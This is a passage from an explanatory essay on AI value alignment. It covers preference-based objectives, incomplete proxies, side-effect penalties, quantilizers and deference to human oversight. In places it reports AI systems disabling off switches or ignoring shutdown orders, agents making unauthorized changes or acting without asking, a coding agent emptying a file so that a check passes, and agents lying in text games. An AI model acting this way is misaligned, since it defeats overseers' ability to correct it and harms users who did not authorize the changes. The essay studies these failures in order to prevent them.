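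Another claim is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences. A system that did this would have no guidance when those preferences change or conflict, and it might have to help the person do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that current training already departs from the claim. Raters usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and this may have little to do with what they want for themselves.

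When a system serves many people, preferentists would have it maximize their combined preferences. They can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone has a utility function, the system has one too, and the system always agrees with any preference that everyone shares, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + ... + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the starting assumptions, because people with incomplete preferences have no exact utility function and comparing one person's utility with another's requires a moral judgement. They also think that no planner could do the calculation for all of humanity, and that no company or government capable of building such a planner has an incentive to make it impartial. Adding up ratings can also go wrong on a small scale. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted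 stories, a simple count favours it, even though the writers may have good reason to veto it.

Their alternative is to align each system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and refusing to harm others. It should also leave people free to change their values, and not manipulate them. The people affected would negotiate these norms, using methods such as moral graphs to help find common ground. Where they could not agree, developers might use norms that people would accept under fair conditions, or let different groups run separate systems.

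In the town, such norms might make the widower's ten-year lease a breach of duty because he could not reverse it, even though it satisfied him. But a negotiation can leave out the next generation, just as a survey can.

Wang objects that role-specific norms can also produce hard choices. A good assistant should respect people's decisions and care about their long-term interests, and when the two conflict there may be no correct way to weigh them. Wang also says that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as a limit on human rationality. This seems unfair, because they argue that rational people can have incomplete preferences and that an assistant should not try to fill the gaps. But role-specific norms do not tell the assistant what to do when they conflict and it has to act.

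### The case for keeping preferences

Relying on people's preferences protects them from those who think they know better. A government that overrides what people want in the name of their real interests can justify almost any policy, and Romania's ban on abortion showed how this can affect reproduction. The people who write the norms for an assistant or the list of central capabilities will tend to be educated and have time to take part. Wang similarly argues that preference data are plentiful, while the alternatives rely more on experts and so tend to be less democratic.

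Defenders can also argue that the critics attack an unnecessarily simple version of preferences. People can have preferences about more than their next meal or click. They can prefer a life in which they keep their promises or have a say in how their town is run, and they can have preferences about how their own preferences change. Researchers can represent incomplete preferences with several scores instead of one, or with a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend some of these methods themselves.

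Richer utility functions are harder to learn, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She could simply like apples more. But if her utility function can depend on whole sequences of events, she could equally value buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and nothing else. As with people's biases, ruling out the second explanation requires assumptions from outside the data.

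The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade cost against quality, and they regard preferences as useful evidence about values. The two sides still disagree about what to do when a well-informed person's preference conflicts with a value that others believe she has. A defender of preferences would usually follow the preference, while someone who treats it as evidence could decide that it was misleading. Outsiders often have strong opinions about meaning, agency and reproduction, so in these areas there is a good case for requiring the person's agreement before acting on such a decision.

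### Preferences in current research

The critique has had a limited effect on technical work, at least up to 2024. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. They also found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on maximizing utility in some form, and only 9% based values on principles.

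These percentages probably overstate how dominant preferences are in the field. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite at least one of four influential works, all of which use human preferences or feedback to train models. Their sample also ends before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution. Pairs of readers gave the same answer 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, 75% on whether it defined values, and 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, although the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%.

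Smart and colleagues want alignment researchers to learn from anthropology, which studies what people value within particular communities and situations. An anthropologist might spend months on a baker's street and come to understand what the bread means to people there. Smart and colleagues do not explain how a developer could use this understanding to train a system with millions of users.

They also report that, because human raters are slow and expensive, some researchers now have language models supply the judgements or simulate the people whose preferences they need. This should worry defenders of preferences as much as critics. A council that surveyed simulated residents could collect a million answers overnight, but it would lose the main advantage of asking about preferences, which is that residents speak for themselves.

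## Acting when the objective is known to be incomplete

Residents need meals and housing now, so the council cannot wait for philosophers to agree on how to represent what people value. It can instead assume that its score leaves something out, and limit what the system does to raise that score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a system will drive omitted attributes to their lowest level, and they also worked out which limits would help in their model.

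### Remedies in the four-attribute town

One remedy is for the system to hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting level. If the proxy scores the other attributes as people value them, any rise in the score is then a real gain. But the score may have no room to rise. In the four-attribute town, holding meaning and agency at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units available, and the current levels of comfort and health, 1 each, are already the best use of the remaining 2 units. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

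The council could instead change the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, it scores the system on the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently add the most utility for their cost. Trading other attributes for these makes people better off only within some distance of the present state, so the council has to check again before the system moves farther than that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising if the system's speed multiplied by the time between checks stays within this distance. In the town, the council would score comfort and health until all four attributes reached 5, then stop at a utility of 20.

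This guarantee requires a system that wastes nothing, meaning it lowers an uncounted attribute only as far as it must to raise a counted one. Otherwise, the system might raise comfort by 0.01 while lowering an uncounted attribute by 100, and its score would still go up. A shorter trial does not help, because a more wasteful system could do the same damage sooner. A council that wanted the best worst-case result would have to switch the system off at once and gain nothing.

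Updating the proxy can also fail to reach the best state. Suppose comfort, health and meaning are all at 3 and agency is at about 8.5, for a utility of 17.5. If the proxy can include only two attributes, it must leave out one of the three equally urgent ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Combining the two remedies solves this. The council scores only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. The system first trades agency for comfort until both are at 6.4, which raises utility to 18.8. It then trades agency for health until both are at 5, which raises utility to 19.4, and comfort for meaning, which raises it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best state if, roughly, each further increase in an attribute adds less utility than the last and takes at least as many resources.

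### Whether people notice in time

In the model, people see the whole state of the world at every check, including the attributes missing from the proxy. The remedies therefore suit a value that the council knows about but cannot write into a score, and they are weakest when nobody is monitoring the value.

Suppose the town's score rises by one point a month from its starting value of 2. Utility peaks in month 8 and returns to its starting level in month 12. A council that surveyed residents about meaning every three months would discover the problem in month 9, with utility at 19.9. A council that surveyed them once a year would find that meaning had already fallen from 7 to 1. A council that never asked would have to rely on complaints, which residents may not make. The widows near Calcutta rarely reported ill health, and Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that risked disempowering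 them.

Since the guarantee limits speed multiplied by the time between checks, a council that learns slowly has to use a slower system. Changes in family size might take five years to show up in the town's records. If the council relied on those records, the system could change the housing only a twentieth as fast as it could with checks every three months. People must also still be able to change the proxy when they notice a problem, and to repair the damage. Repair may be impossible once the parks committee's experienced members have gone.

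### Penalties for side effects

A system can't hold an attribute fixed if nobody has told it what the attribute is. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on disrupting the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a system the total reward

r − β × d

where r is the reward for its task, d is the distance between the present state and some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot would walk around a vase but would still break eggs when asked for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

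Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the present state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R measures how easily the system can reach x, from 0 for impossible to 1. Three vases that can each be intact or broken make eight possible states, and the system can reach all of them while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so a system that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

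Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small gridworlds. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. In another, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the system earns a reward for taking the vase off. The table gives the results for a version of relative reachability in which a state counts for less the longer it takes to reach.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
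|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Takes the sushi away from the diner | Saves the vase |
| The world if the system had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Takes the vase off, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the baseline in the last row. Their own penalty, attainable utility preservation, changes the reward for taking action a in state s to

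R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Each Qᵢ is how well the system could do at an auxiliary goal after taking the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Many goals depend on the same things, so a system that stays able to pursue a range of them will probably stay able to pursue the right one. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. In the gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough for cautious behaviour.

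Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that hides to avoid being switched off can pursue more goals than one that accepts shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the "never acted" baseline, systems penalized only for losses disabled an off switch, while systems penalized for any difference did not. But a version of Turner and colleagues' system that learned by trial and error still disabled its switch, because its penalty compared only the next step and the shutdown came later. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing longer simulated futures.

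### What a baseline protects

A penalty on change protects bad conditions along with good ones. If flats on a damp estate would stay damp without the system, repairing them counts as a disruption. The council can lower the weight of the penalty until the repairs go ahead, but that also reduces the penalty for closing the committee's room. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable change more than penalizing losses does.

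The starting-state baseline could be dangerous for reproduction. The birth of a child changes the town irreversibly, so a system with this baseline would have a reason to prevent it, just as it took the sushi from the diner. Comparing the town with what it would have been without the system avoids this, but nobody can observe that town. The stepwise baseline is easier to calculate, but it treats each loss as normal as soon as it happens. Once the committee has missed a meeting, the system judges its next action against a state in which the meeting was already missed. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the system would not be penalized for spilling the coffee.

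Both penalties also measure what the system can still bring about, which may differ from what residents can do. If the system could restart the committee at any time, closing the committee would hardly reduce the system's abilities, even if the residents could not restart it themselves. An empowerment measure would come closer to registering the residents' loss.

### Side effects of language-model agents

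Language-model agents now cause side effects in real software as well as in gridworlds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successful runs they also made a change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer.

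When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of cases, despite an instruction to ask. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though both achieved the goal about equally often. The test measured whether changes were authorized, not whether they were harmful, so some may have been welcome.

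*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on coding tasks. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the first file. A user who checked only the combined file would be satisfied.

The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm the researchers were looking for. Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had already led weaker models to cause this harm, so the figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The results show that stronger models make many of the same mistakes, and that checking whether the task is complete will not reveal them.

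*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to such agents. Smaller language models score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight rises after each violation and falls after each safe step, which over time keeps the rate of violations near a target the user chooses.

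They tried this on text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In ten runs of one game, an agent without the penalty committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35 earned by always taking the safest action.

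The method worked here because the researchers already knew which values to watch. Each small model checked for a particular fault, such as dishonesty or unfairness, and another model counted the violations. Overman and Bayati note that in many real settings such feedback would be sparse or unreliable, and that controlling an average rate protects poorly against rare catastrophes. In the town, if no model checked for a loss of meaning, that loss would never raise the weight of the penalty.

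### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

A designer can also limit how hard the system optimizes. Cross and colleagues recommend a method Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans human planners might draw up, each with its usual probability. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

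A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of plans that people would choose. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of picking a plan as people would, even if designers do not know what the harm is.

Suppose planners are equally likely to produce any of 1,000 plans, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan would do 1,000 points of hidden damage by destroying something nobody measures, and the rest would do none.

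| Method | Average score | Most damage to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 50 | 1 |
| Pick from the top half | 75 | 2 |
| Pick from the top tenth | 95 | 10 |
| Pick from the top hundredth | 99.5 | 100 |
| Pick the best plan | 100 | 1,000 |

Picking from the top tenth gives up five points of score and cuts the possible damage by 99%. But the bound depends on the quality of the base distribution. If planners have always built flats too small for children, the quantilizer will probably do so too. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. With q at one tenth, a harmful sequence of twelve monthly plans could become up to 10¹² times as likely as among human planners, so the council would do better to choose a year's plan at once. A quantilizer will also never pick an excellent plan that no human planner would have produced.

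Aspiration-based designs give a system a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximize. Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver present one such design in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). Their system receives an acceptable range for several measures, then plans its actions so that the expected totals fall within that range. Usually many plans meet the target, so the system can choose among them by other criteria, such as avoiding unusual behaviour.

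For the four-attribute town, a target score of 10 would be ideal if the system reached it without waste, for a utility of 20. But the system could also reach 10 with comfort and health at 5 each and meaning and agency at zero, for a utility of 10. A target removes the incentive to raise the score further but gives the system no reason to protect the attributes the score omits. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on how the system chooses among the plans that meet the target.

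### Capability and catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a system with a fixed objective needs some such limit once it is capable enough. They study objectives that score only outcomes. A system that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes achieves little but also does little harm. A robot with an untrained controller, for instance, just falls over. A highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something people would hate. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes.

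Their main theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that an objective must contain to keep a perfect optimizer above the threshold. In simplified form,

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the average chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome. D grows as the threshold rises further above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and pursuing an arbitrary objective is worth about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so designers would have to collect billions of choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent would need far more.

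The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is not true of people's values. A resident who would hate one town without a committee would probably hate another like it. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value, where p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If the groups are so broad that a capable system can nearly always reach an outcome in any given group, p is close to 1 and the bound in the example drops to about 2.3 bits. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be out of reach together, which would keep p small, and how much the result matters in practice depends on whether they are right.

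They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information designers can supply, some objective limited to that information will do better than acting in ignorance, provided the system stays close enough to a harmless starting policy. But the theorem does not show that the council's own score is such an objective, or where to stop. It also covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues hope that learning from people during use will reduce the danger, but leave the question of when it does to later work.

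### Deferring to people

A system that is unsure of its objective has a reason to keep learning from people. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell model this as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. The robot gains by watching and asking, and the person gains by teaching, even when that means acting differently than she would alone.

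The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. Suppose the plan has an unknown value U to the person, and she always decides correctly. Proposing the plan is then worth the average of max(U, 0) to the robot, because she stops every plan with a negative value. This average is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off.

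Suppose the town's system wants to turn the committee's room into a clinic. It assigns an 80% probability to the change being worth 2 and 20% to its being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. Asking the council is worth 1.6, because the council would refuse in the bad case. Asking is still better if the council errs less than about 38% of the time. But if the system is 99% sure that the clinic is an improvement, it will ask only if the council errs less than about 2.5% of the time.

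Deference fails when the true value is missing from the possibilities the system considers. Suppose every reward function it can represent ignores the committee and assigns the clinic a value of 2. The system is then certain of that value, and any chance of a mistaken refusal makes asking worse than acting. If residents object, it will attribute their objections to error. More objections will not help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which errors in a system's model lead it to ignore an order to shut down.

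Designers could make the system account for the possibility that some unknown value is at stake, but they would have to choose how likely that is and how much could be lost. Inverse reward design similarly maintains uncertainty about the value of features absent from the design setting, but only if the system can represent those features. A fixed rule to obey shutdown orders would avoid relying on the system's estimates, but the system would also obey mistaken orders. Neither the added uncertainty nor the shutdown rule helps if the council sees nothing wrong with the clinic and approves it.

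### The price of each approach

| Approach | What it gives up | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hold unmentioned attributes fixed | Any improvement that draws on them | A way to tell what must not change |
| Update the proxy at intervals | Speed | Regular knowledge of everything that matters |
| Penalize side effects | Some of the changes people want | A baseline and a weight for the penalty |
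| Use a quantilizer | Plans better than any a person would try | A set of plans that are mostly harmless |
| Aim for a target | Gains beyond the target | The target, and a way to choose among plans that meet it |
| Defer to people | Time and attention | Sound judgement, and possibilities that include the true value |

Side-effect penalties, quantilizers and running the system slowly can all protect a value that nobody has named. All three stay close to how things already are or how people already act, so they limit AI most on the tasks where people hope to gain most from it, such as finding a cure that no doctor would have thought of. That limit seems worth accepting for the town's housing, because people already know how to build decent flats and a mistake could affect a whole generation.

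The council may still find caution hard to defend. A neighbouring town that let its system run at full speed would have better scores within months, and at first its residents would be better off too.
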